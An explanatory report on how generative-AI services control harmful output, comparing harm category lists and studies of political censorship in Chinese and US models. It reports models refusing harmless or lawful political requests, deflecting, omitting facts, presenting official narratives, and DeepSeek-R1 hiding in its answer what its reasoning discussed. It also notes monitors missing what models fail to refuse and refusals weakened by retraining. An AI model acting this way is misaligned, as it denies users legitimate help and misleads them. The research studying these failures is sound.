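# Harmful and false content from generative AI: political topics, violence, rumours, and how providers judge whether the remaining risk is controllable

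## How a generative AI service produces content and where it can be stopped

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Most people use it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can draft a letter, but it can also write a false news story, a threat or propaganda, so the companies that offer it add controls. Some harmful content still gets through, and somebody has to judge whether the amount is acceptable. That judgement is easier to follow if you know where the controls are.

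### The model and the service around it

Every generative AI service is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on an enormous body of text or images. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding one likely piece of text after another. A chatbot connected to a search engine still writes this way. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) explains that it composes its answer afresh from the pages it receives. A model therefore needs only the patterns found in accounts of events to write a fluent account of one that never happened.

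Users usually reach a model through a service, which a provider builds by adding hidden instructions (the system prompt), search, filters and account rules. The provider may or may not have trained the model itself. A service can change overnight while its model stays the same. On 10 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, named misinformation and disinformation when asked about the biggest threat to Western civilization. A day later, it named falling birth rates in response to the same question. According to Çetin and colleagues, xAI had quietly altered the system prompt.

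### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a news report on a riot last night in a real, named town, with an injury count and a quotation from the police, but no riot took place.

The first chance to prevent the false report of a riot comes when the developer chooses training data. China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which lists 31 types of risk, requires providers to sample each data source and reject any with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content. Providers must then filter the remaining data, for instance with keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. Filtering can remove a bomb-making manual, but it does very little to prevent the false report, because newspapers contain many reports of real riots, and a model that has learned to write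 true reports can also write false ones.

Developers next train the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers, so that it favours some responses and avoids others. Refusals come largely from this training. For example, the model can learn to refuse a request for a fake report that the user plainly means to pass off as real, or to label the report as fiction. But it can't learn from this training about events that happen after the training ends.

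An input filter may check the user's prompt before the model receives it. The filter can be a keyword list or a guard model, which is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can block a whole subject. In May 2024, before the European Parliament elections, Microsoft blocked election questions in its Copilot chatbot this way. Çetin and colleagues found evidence of the block in the web page's code, which contained an element named "meta-disclaimer" and a stock sentence in place of Copilot's usual answer. A comparable block on riots would stop the false report, but it would also stop a pupil's essay on 1968 and a resident's question about whether the rumour is true. The filter cannot determine from the prompt alone whether the riot took place.

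A search function could help check whether a story is false. It fetches pages and gives the model extracts from them. The provider influences the result by choosing which pages to index, how to rank them and which extracts to use. A lack of local press coverage would be a good hint that the story is false, though a weaker one in the first hours after a supposed event. If a rumour is already spreading, the search may just return the rumour.

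The model now refuses or answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires it to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer everything else. It is hard to tell whether the riot request meets the "obviously" standard, because a screenwriter or a police trainer might send the same words. The model also has options between refusing and answering in full, such as moving the story to an invented town or replying that it found no such event. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another option, in which the company can add instructions to the system prompt in real time to steer the answer when a classifier detects probable misuse. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the answer.

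An output filter then examines what the model has produced. It catches gory pictures and incitements to violence that result from innocent-looking prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a monitor in the company's image generator that checks the prompt and any uploaded picture, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. The output filter is of limited use for the riot report. A classifier may find a call to attack someone, but a sober, well-written false report looks just like a true one.

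If the user also asked for a photograph of the riot, the provider can label it. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself that carries less detail but is more likely to survive a screenshot. People can still share the labelled picture, and the label shows that AI made it, not whether the scene is false. The written report carries no such mark once someone pastes it into a message.

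After that, the provider depends on someone noticing the content and reporting it. The Chinese standard requires a channel for complaints, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites reports from people who receive a shared chat. But the person who asked for the fake has no reason to complain, and readers who come across it elsewhere may not know which service generated it.

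Human review comes last. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff examine a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's pattern of behaviour, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent. The staff may dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it, and OpenAI notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. This is the first stage at which someone can check whether a reported riot happened, but by then the report may be in circulation, and a ban prevents only later ones. Review can also cover many conversations at once. One riot report might be a short story, but four hundred about the same town look like a campaign. Anthropic condenses many interactions into summaries to find account-level patterns such as automated influence operations.

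A refusal and a filter may look identical to the user, who receives a polite sentence instead of the requested article. A refusal comes from the model and may vary between attempts at the same prompt. A filter is separate from the model and blocks or replaces a prompt or an answer, and the provider can change it without retraining anything. A flag marks a prompt, answer or account for further checking, and the user may receive the full answer in the meantime.

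### Why outsiders rarely see the failures

A generative AI provider judges content that its own system is writing, usually for one reader. Social media companies instead moderate posts that people have already written, which usually have other readers who can object. Çetin and colleagues call the AI provider's dual role "the creator and the censor". According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), generative AI services display their output immediately, so they rely on automated systems rather than human moderators to make each decision. People still do some of the work, often as contract or gig workers who help train those systems and repeatedly see disturbing material.

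Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a study of political refusals across ten models, that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Similarly, only the user sees a harmful answer that the model fails to block, unless they publish it. Restrictions on a model also apply to requests, which people can rephrase endlessly, and they affect private tasks such as drafting and translating that platform moderation never covered.

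Researchers therefore have to send their own prompts and record the responses. When AI Forensics, the organisation behind the report by Çetin and colleagues, did this for the 2024 European elections, Copilot refused 90% of English prompts and 28% of German ones. Three months later the English figure had dropped to about 30%, and Microsoft had given little public explanation.

Some companies run both the AI tool and the platform where people post its output. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies 14 social media platforms that describe how they govern the output of their built-in AI tools. Five of them (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and YouTube) disclose that they watermark this output, which allows automatic labelling when someone posts it. If a user makes the riot picture with a platform's own tool and posts it there, the company can act both when the picture is generated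 and when it is posted.

### Measuring a control and the risk that remains

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for news articles in a day, and 100 of them ask for invented events in order to deceive. Without controls, the model would write all 100, which is the inherent risk. A filter stops 90 of them, so its detection rate is 90%. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 honest requests, a false alarm rate of 2%. The ten deceptive articles that still get out are the residual risk, and how much they matter depends on the harm each could do. Even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, more than two thirds of the 288 blocked requests are honest, because honest requests are so much more common.

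Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the same quantities on a real system. They gave a small open-weight model 720 prompts from collections of harmful requests and 250 harmless prompts from a set that tests for excessive caution. Alone, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts (73.2%) and refused three of the harmless ones (1.2%). The researchers then put a filter called Jev in front of the model. Jev estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and they blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or above. With the filter, the model answered 17 harmful prompts (2.4%), but the system turned away 27 harmless ones (10.8%). Jev blocked 24 of these, including "What is suicide?", and the model refused the other three.

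In another arrangement, the researchers blocked only the prompts with the highest scores and checked the model's answers to the doubtful ones. This lowered the share of wrongly rejected prompts to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful prompts answered to 5.6%. Software counted a prompt as answered whenever it found no refusal or block, so these figures need some care. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. A better model can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer handling of unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer needless refusals.

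OpenAI published the results of a test of its image generator with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The model made a safe image for 77.0% of the prompts. The safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe image. The blocks caught about 95% of the cases that the test counted as unsafe. The test yields no false alarm rate, because it contained no ordinary requests. It also does not measure the inherent risk, because the model had already been through data filtering and the other safeguards were running. OpenAI warns that the figures do not represent everyday use, so the 1.09% rate cannot be applied to its total output. Even a tiny rate would matter at that volume. The Next Web reports OpenAI's own count of more than 3 billion images a week, so one unsafe image in a million would mean more than 3,000 a week.

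Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that filters tend to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Multiplying the miss rates of successive layers can therefore greatly underestimate the residual risk. If the model answers one harmful request in ten and the filter misses one in ten, multiplying gives one in a hundred, but the share that gets through can be much higher.

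### Which controls the provider keeps

The provider of a hosted service, which runs the model on computers it operates or rents, can intervene at all of the stages above. Often a second company builds its own product on the hosted model, and the two companies divide this work. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that customers building such products send Anthropic a scrambled identifier for each user, so that Anthropic can trace violations more precisely. It also suggests that they add filters and suspend repeat offenders.

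When the model runs on a user's phone or laptop, the prompt may never reach the provider. The State Administration for Market Regulation still requires some controls in this case. Users must activate the service through official channels, and a module on the device must review output with tools such as keyword lists and keep safety logs. The provider must update the lists whenever the device goes online. While the device is offline, the lists become outdated and no reviewer sees flagged output.

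Providers have the least control over open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it without the original filters or account rules. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the provider's serving system, which apply only to that service, from restrictions in the weights, which are copied with the model. Refusal training is therefore included in every copy, although whoever holds a copy can weaken the refusals by training it further. A company that offers its copy to the public becomes a provider itself and has to supply the missing controls.

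| Control | Hosted service | Model on the user's device | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider can revise it | Provider can revise it by update | Stays in the copy unless its holder retrains it |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them | Run on the device; provider updates them online | Whoever runs the copy decides |
| Account suspension | Available | Depends on activation and connection | Unavailable to the original developer |
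| Human review | Available | Only for logs that reach the provider | Unavailable to the original developer |
| Repair after release | Provider changes the service directly | Provider sends an update | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

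## Which outputs count as harmful: the main category lists compared

When a filter is said to catch 90% of harmful requests, the figure refers to requests that its written policy defines as harmful. Refusal training and human review also depend on such a policy. These policies cover different things, partly because laws differ between countries and partly because the policies serve different purposes.

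### The 31 risks in the Chinese standard

China's list is Appendix A of GB/T 45654-2025, the same national standard that tells providers when to refuse. The standard, in full the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The appendix sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- Violations of socialist core values (8): inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading "false and harmful information"; and any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.
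- Discrimination (9): by ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation or health, and of any other type.
- Commercial violations (5): infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition, and other violations.
- Violations of other people's rights (7): endangering someone's physical or mental health, using their likeness without permission, defaming their reputation, defaming their honour, invading their privacy, misusing their personal information, and infringing other rights.
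- Failures in specific services (2): inaccurate content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, and unreliable content that contains no gross error but cannot help the user.

The last group applies to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. For example, a seriously wrong explanation of compound interest is a listed risk in a financial information service, but in a general chatbot it counts only if it fits another entry, such as false and harmful information.

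Each entry is a phrase without a definition, and four of the 31 are catch-alls. Under the standard, providers write their own procedures and criteria for recognising each risk, so two providers can use the same 31 headings and count different things. One entry covers violence, obscenity and pornography together, so its total doesn't show how much of the content was violent.

The appendix is labelled "for reference", but it matters in practice because the standard uses these 31 risks to calculate a service's qualified rate. The standard also requires a provider's keyword library to have at least 200 keywords for each risk under socialist core values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it sets no minimum for the other three groups.

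### Lists written for other jobs

The generative AI profile in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), written for voluntary use by organisations, names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some concern content: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents confidently; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene or abusive content. Others are information integrity, data privacy, intellectual property, information security and harmful bias. The remaining three are environmental impacts, poor interaction between people and AI (such as over-reliance), and untraceable components from suppliers. The profile suggests actions for reducing the risks but does not prohibit any of this content.

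AILuminate is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing chatbots, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It needs categories that many graders can apply in the same way. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out 12 hazards:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
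- Contextual: sexual content and specialized advice, which testers can leave out where they don't matter.

The physical and nonphysical hazards are intended as a minimum for every region, and some providers are expected to be stricter. MLCommons still uses these 12 categories. Its benchmark leaves out bias because it examines one answer at a time, and bias may only show over repeated interactions. China's standard, by contrast, devotes nine of its 31 entries to discrimination.

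Providers also write rules for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for every user under 15 headings, including weapons, violence and hateful behaviour, disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Most of the rules concern what people do with the service, so a paragraph that is acceptable in a novel can be forbidden in a message to voters.

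The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes nine labels that a guard model can attach to text: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to override the model's instructions).

### Where politics, violence and falsehood appear

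| List | Politics | Violence | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025, Appendix A | Subversion, separatism, national security and national image | Promotion of violence; terrorism and extremism | "False and harmful information"; gross inaccuracy in specific services |
| NIST | No category | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Confabulation; information integrity |
| AILuminate | No category, but voting advice needs a disclaimer | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | No general category; covers defamation of living people |
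| Anthropic | Deception and disruption in elections and civic processes | Incitement, weapons, glorifying graphic violence | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns |
| Qwen3Guard | Deliberate falsehood about government, history or public figures | Instructions for violence and depictions of it | No general category; covers political falsehood and defamation |

The lists differ most on politics. The Chinese standard restricts certain political positions, such as support for separatism, even when someone argues for them honestly, whereas Anthropic restricts methods, such as faking a candidate's statement or deceiving people about how to vote. Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", but its definition covers only deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods that risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. It excludes accurate criticism of a government, even though Qwen3Guard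 comes from a Chinese company. A provider that relied on this label alone would miss much of what the Chinese standard lists. AILuminate permits an answer that demeans people for their political affiliation, because its hate category protects only sensitive personal characteristics.

On violence, the lists disagree mainly about whether describing it counts as harmful. Ghosh and colleagues accept an answer that describes a violent crime and reject one that enables, encourages or endorses it. The Chinese standard likewise refers to promoting violence. Qwen3Guard's definition includes depictions of violence, which could cover a battle scene or a war reporter's account.

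Falsehood is the hardest category to define, since a grader may not know what is true. NIST separates misinformation, which people produce or spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which they spread in order to deceive. The same invented statistic can therefore be either, depending on the intent of the person spreading it. AILuminate mostly avoids the problem by having graders check whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice has a disclaimer, regardless of whether it is accurate. An answer with the wrong polling date passes if it warns the user to verify it.

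Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on where the line between safe and harmful is drawn. The model marks doubtful cases "controversial", and its operator can treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team scored both modes with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful. On Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored higher in loose mode (81.3) than in strict mode (68.8). This reversal in the same model suggests that the people who labelled the two sets had different ideas of what is harmful. *SingGuard*, another guard model, takes the policy as an input each time it runs, so an operator can change the categories without retraining it.

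### Illegal, harmful but legal, or against the rules

An output can be restricted because it is illegal, because it is legal but harmful, or because it breaks the provider's rules. The lists often mix these three grounds.

The Chinese rules combine the first two in one phrase, "illegal and unhealthy information". The standard's February 2024 predecessor defined this as 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types of information from a separate regulation on online content. For AI services, both versions apply the phrase mainly to the first 29 risks in the appendix, without marking which are illegal. If a provider finds that 3 percent of a data source is "illegal and unhealthy", readers can't tell from that figure how much of the 3 percent is illegal.

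Laws also differ between countries. Ghosh and colleagues apply one policy in every region, although their violent crimes category refers to "unlawful" violence and countries disagree about what that includes. Anthropic deals with this by prohibiting users from breaking the laws of their own jurisdiction, and it adds further rules, such as a ban on erotic chats, which are lawful between adults in many countries. Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" label expressly covers behaviour that is not illegal, including insults and stereotypes.

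Campaign material is a clear case of content that is lawful but against a provider's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers even a truthful email to 50,000 supporters, but not help with a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it wants to give governments and the public more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic also once broadly banned lobbying and campaign content, but reconsidered after users complained that the ban obstructed legitimate work such as policy research. Both companies are American, so a difference in national law can't explain why their rules now differ.

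A provider can also waive its own rules. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners. Neither can waive the law, and OpenAI warns users that following its rules does not replace meeting legal requirements. A provider's rules can conflict with a country's law. For example, Anthropic forbids people to use its models to identify content for a government to censor, regardless of that country's law.

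### Three hard examples

A historian might ask a model who ordered a massacre, how the killers carried it out and how many people died. AILuminate allows a factual answer, because describing a crime does not encourage it. If the answer has to quote the killers' propaganda, an exception for educational and documentary material applies. Anthropic's policy prohibits the answer only if it glorifies the killing or deceives readers about what happened. The relevant NIST category would be confabulation, such as an invented death toll or a citation to a nonexistent archive. Qwen3Guard is more likely to flag the answer, since a detailed account depicts violence, but its political category would not apply to a truthful answer.

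Under the Chinese standard, the result may depend on which massacre the historian asks about. The standard requires a set of test questions that a model should not refuse, including some on history. A question about the Nanjing massacre of 1937, in which Japanese troops killed Chinese civilians and prisoners, fits that requirement easily. An accurate answer about the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could still count as harming the national image or undermining social stability. The appendix names neither event, and its entries on national image and social stability have no exception for true statements.

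Next, a comedian asks for a speech in which a serving finance minister promises to repay the national debt with lottery winnings. The comedian will publish it under the minister's real name, clearly marked as satire. Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", so the speech needs the label to qualify. Without it, the speech could break the rules on disinformation and on fabricated political statements. The labelled version also seems to fall outside Qwen3Guard's political category, because it would deceive few readers, and outside NIST's definition of disinformation, which requires an intent to deceive or cause harm.

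AILuminate is less clear about the comedian's speech. It lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot should not say in its own voice, but its defamation rule exempts fictional characters and people who died at least 25 years ago, not living politicians. An absurd promise about lottery tickets probably does not harm the minister's reputation. If the comedian adds an invented bribe, the answer contains a verifiably false statement that could harm it, and a grader would have good reason to fail the answer. The Chinese appendix has no exception for satire. Depending on the provider's criteria, the speech could count as defamation of reputation or honour, harm to the national image, or false and harmful information.

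OpenAI would allow help with a speech that a comedian performs, but not deceptive synthetic media or mass-produced satire against a candidate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how its image generator responds to some requests, those for scenes of election interference, by drawing cartoons instead of refusing. This leaves room for social commentary and makes viewers less likely to mistake the picture for evidence.

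In the last example, a user has heard an unconfirmed report that a local bank is running out of cash and asks for a post to warn the neighbours. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so a false report can become true if enough people believe it and withdraw their money.

Qwen3Guard has no obvious category for a post that spreads an unconfirmed report of a bank in trouble. Its political label covers government actions, historical events and public figures, and applies only to claims that are demonstrably untrue. AILuminate doesn't cover the post either, because its defamation rule protects living people and not banks. If the post also tells neighbours to withdraw their savings, AILuminate treats it as financial advice, which it allows with a disclaimer even if the bank is sound.

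Anthropic prohibits misleading information about an entity or event, which probably covers a post that presents hearsay as fact but might not cover one that says the story is unconfirmed. NIST draws a similar distinction, since it counts acknowledging uncertainty as part of information integrity. As an example of the damage a false report can do, NIST cites an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread widely and caused a brief drop in the stock market.

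Under the Chinese standard, a provider could restrict the post on two grounds. The first is "false and harmful information", which, at least on a literal reading, requires somebody to establish that the claim is false. The second is "undermining social stability", which could justify blocking the warning even if the bank really is running out of cash.

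## Politically sensitive content

"Politically sensitive" can refer to content that a state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system in China or denial of the Holocaust in Germany. It can also refer to questions on which citizens legitimately disagree, such as abortion, gun control or immigration in the United States. The two are easy to confuse, and a control that is appropriate for one can be inappropriate for the other.

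### Forbidden content and contested questions

A provider has to withhold content that the law forbids, for instance through refusal training or an output filter. But when citizens disagree about a question, they need accurate answers that treat each side fairly, and a refusal doesn't give them that. If a model declines to discuss whether Taiwan should become independent, a Chinese tester could count that as a pass. The test described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) would count the refusal as a fault, because it treats unjustified refusals of political questions as a form of bias.

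Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that a 2023 Chinese regulation banned the same kinds of political content before the national standard described earlier. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services finished this process in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, audits the models and can fine companies or shut them down.

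Pan and Xu also distinguish subjects that the Chinese government suppresses completely, such as protests and dissidents, from subjects such as Taiwan, where it allows discussion but censors views that differ from its own. A provider can comply on protests by withholding the answer, but on Taiwan it can also repeat the official position, which gives the user an answer that looks complete.

Users routinely raise contested questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week before the November elections. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. On Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more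 than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

### How the setting of a request changes the response

A model with a high refusal rate may have political restrictions, or it may be cautious about everything. To distinguish between the two, in September 2026 Liu and colleagues sent ten models requests that differed only in their political features. Four models came from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, the American Llama-3.1-8B and the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B.

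The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, including the minimum wage, voter identification and online speech. In each one, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and nonviolent. Three features vary:

- Setting: the request takes place in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. A request about the minimum wage names Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or Riverton and Oakvale. Apart from the cities and the name of the government, the wording stays the same.
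- Potential for collective action: the citizen wants to organise other people, for instance in a petition or a one-day strike, or wants to research and write something alone.
- Political direction: the citizen supports the government's policy or opposes it.

This table gives the share of English requests that each group of models openly refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
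|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused requests set in China about 62 percentage points more often than the same requests set abroad. Foreign and fictional settings gave similar results, so naming a place does not by itself explain the gap. In one case, Kimi gave a citizen in Canada a detailed plan for a lawful petition. When the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

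The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points when a request involved organising others, and by 15 points when it opposed the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests to criticise it without involving others. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. Rulers can learn from complaints, but a crowd can threaten them even if it starts out supportive. The researchers also tested harmless activities, such as a book drive for a library, to check whether the models simply avoid helping with events. For these activities, organising others raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

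Even so, a 41.7% refusal rate is high for criticism that involves nobody else. The models do not seem to confuse such criticism with mobilisation. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three completed the task and correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests to organise people in China.

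The language of the request also matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising others barely changed, but the gap between Chinese and foreign settings shrank by about 42 points, to roughly 20. This was partly because the Chinese models more often avoided the request without refusing it. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English. The Chinese-language figures are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody had yet settled their disagreements.

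The evidence gave only limited support to the broader claim that Chinese models are especially prone to refuse political requests of every kind. The researchers compared 58 harmful political requests, on matters such as rigging elections, with 58 equally severe non-political ones. The difference between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. However, chance could easily produce such a figure with only eight models, since about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four give a difference at least that large. That extra difference also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive US models.

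Liu and colleagues warn that their design cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. The experiment shows that changing the place names changes the response, but Chinese and US models also differ in their training data, training methods and the decisions of the companies behind them. The researchers leave three explanations open: companies may make their models refuse broadly because they are unsure what regulators will punish, safety training on other topics may also make the models cautious about politics, or state media may have influenced the training data.

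Chinese law alone may not explain the refusals, since the US models also refused far more often when a request concerned China. When a request involved organising others, the US models' refusal rate rose by about 22 points if the aim was to oppose the government and by about 7 if it was to support it. This difference would be consistent with concern for protesters' safety, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

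### Refusal, deflection, omission and official narrative

An answer can withhold information without being a refusal. Research on Chinese models describes four forms of withholding:

- Open refusal: the user receives an apology, an error message or a blank reply.
- Deflection: the user receives a reply that avoids the request, for instance by changing the subject or recommending official channels.
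- Omission: the answer addresses the question but leaves out key facts. One Chinese model described the government's management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.
- Official narrative: the answer presents the government's position as fact. Another response, to a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, stated that no official information in China identified him as one.

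Both examples come from Pan and Xu, who also found fabricated answers. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five US models released between 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the US models refused more than 2.8%.

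The researchers also measured how often each model's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models they scored. BaiChuan refused the most, but its rate was 8.3%. A ranking by refusals alone would therefore make DeepSeek look much better than BaiChuan, even though DeepSeek was more likely to give a wrong answer. The US models made these errors too, so some of DeepSeek's errors are ordinary mistakes, and the 22% does not measure censorship alone.

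Besides censorship, weaker technology or training on Chinese text might explain the refusals. Weaker technology would presumably affect harmless questions as well, but the difference between Chinese and US models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Training on Chinese text would presumably matter most when the question is in Chinese. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and US models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 regulation took effect, refused least, but its academic origins might explain this just as well. Like Liu and colleagues, Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

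*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 for content that appears in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes first, but not in its final answer. The researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Only 12 prompts (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

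The 1.9% is not directly comparable with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because the studies counted refusals differently. Pan and Xu searched for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals, so a polite apology that never named the topic would fall among the 72. The questions also differed, and a request to comment on a "social issue" leaves more room for a vague answer than a question about a jailed dissident.

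Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler omissions by feeding R1's reasoning into another DeepSeek model, V3, and comparing V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. In answers about broad themes, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did, and both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence of propaganda, because both words are also common in policy discussions and two models can differ in style for reasons unrelated to censorship. The 72 answers that dropped the topic altogether are stronger evidence of censorship.

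Chinese official narratives also reach models developed outside China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. If a state controls much of what people publish in a language, a model trained on that text can pick up the state's view even if its provider doesn't intend it. Chinese speakers abroad are then exposed to censorship meant for people in China, a harm that *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also raises.

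### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure balance

The two companies have published tests that use one model to grade another's answers to contested questions, but they define the problem differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite sides, for example a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a matching request for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and it yields three scores:

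- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for instance through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals is the share of requests that the model declines.

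Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and refused 5% of requests. Llama 4 refused the most, at 9%. Acknowledging opposing perspectives isn't always desirable, since a student who asks for a one-sided debate speech may not want the rebuttal.

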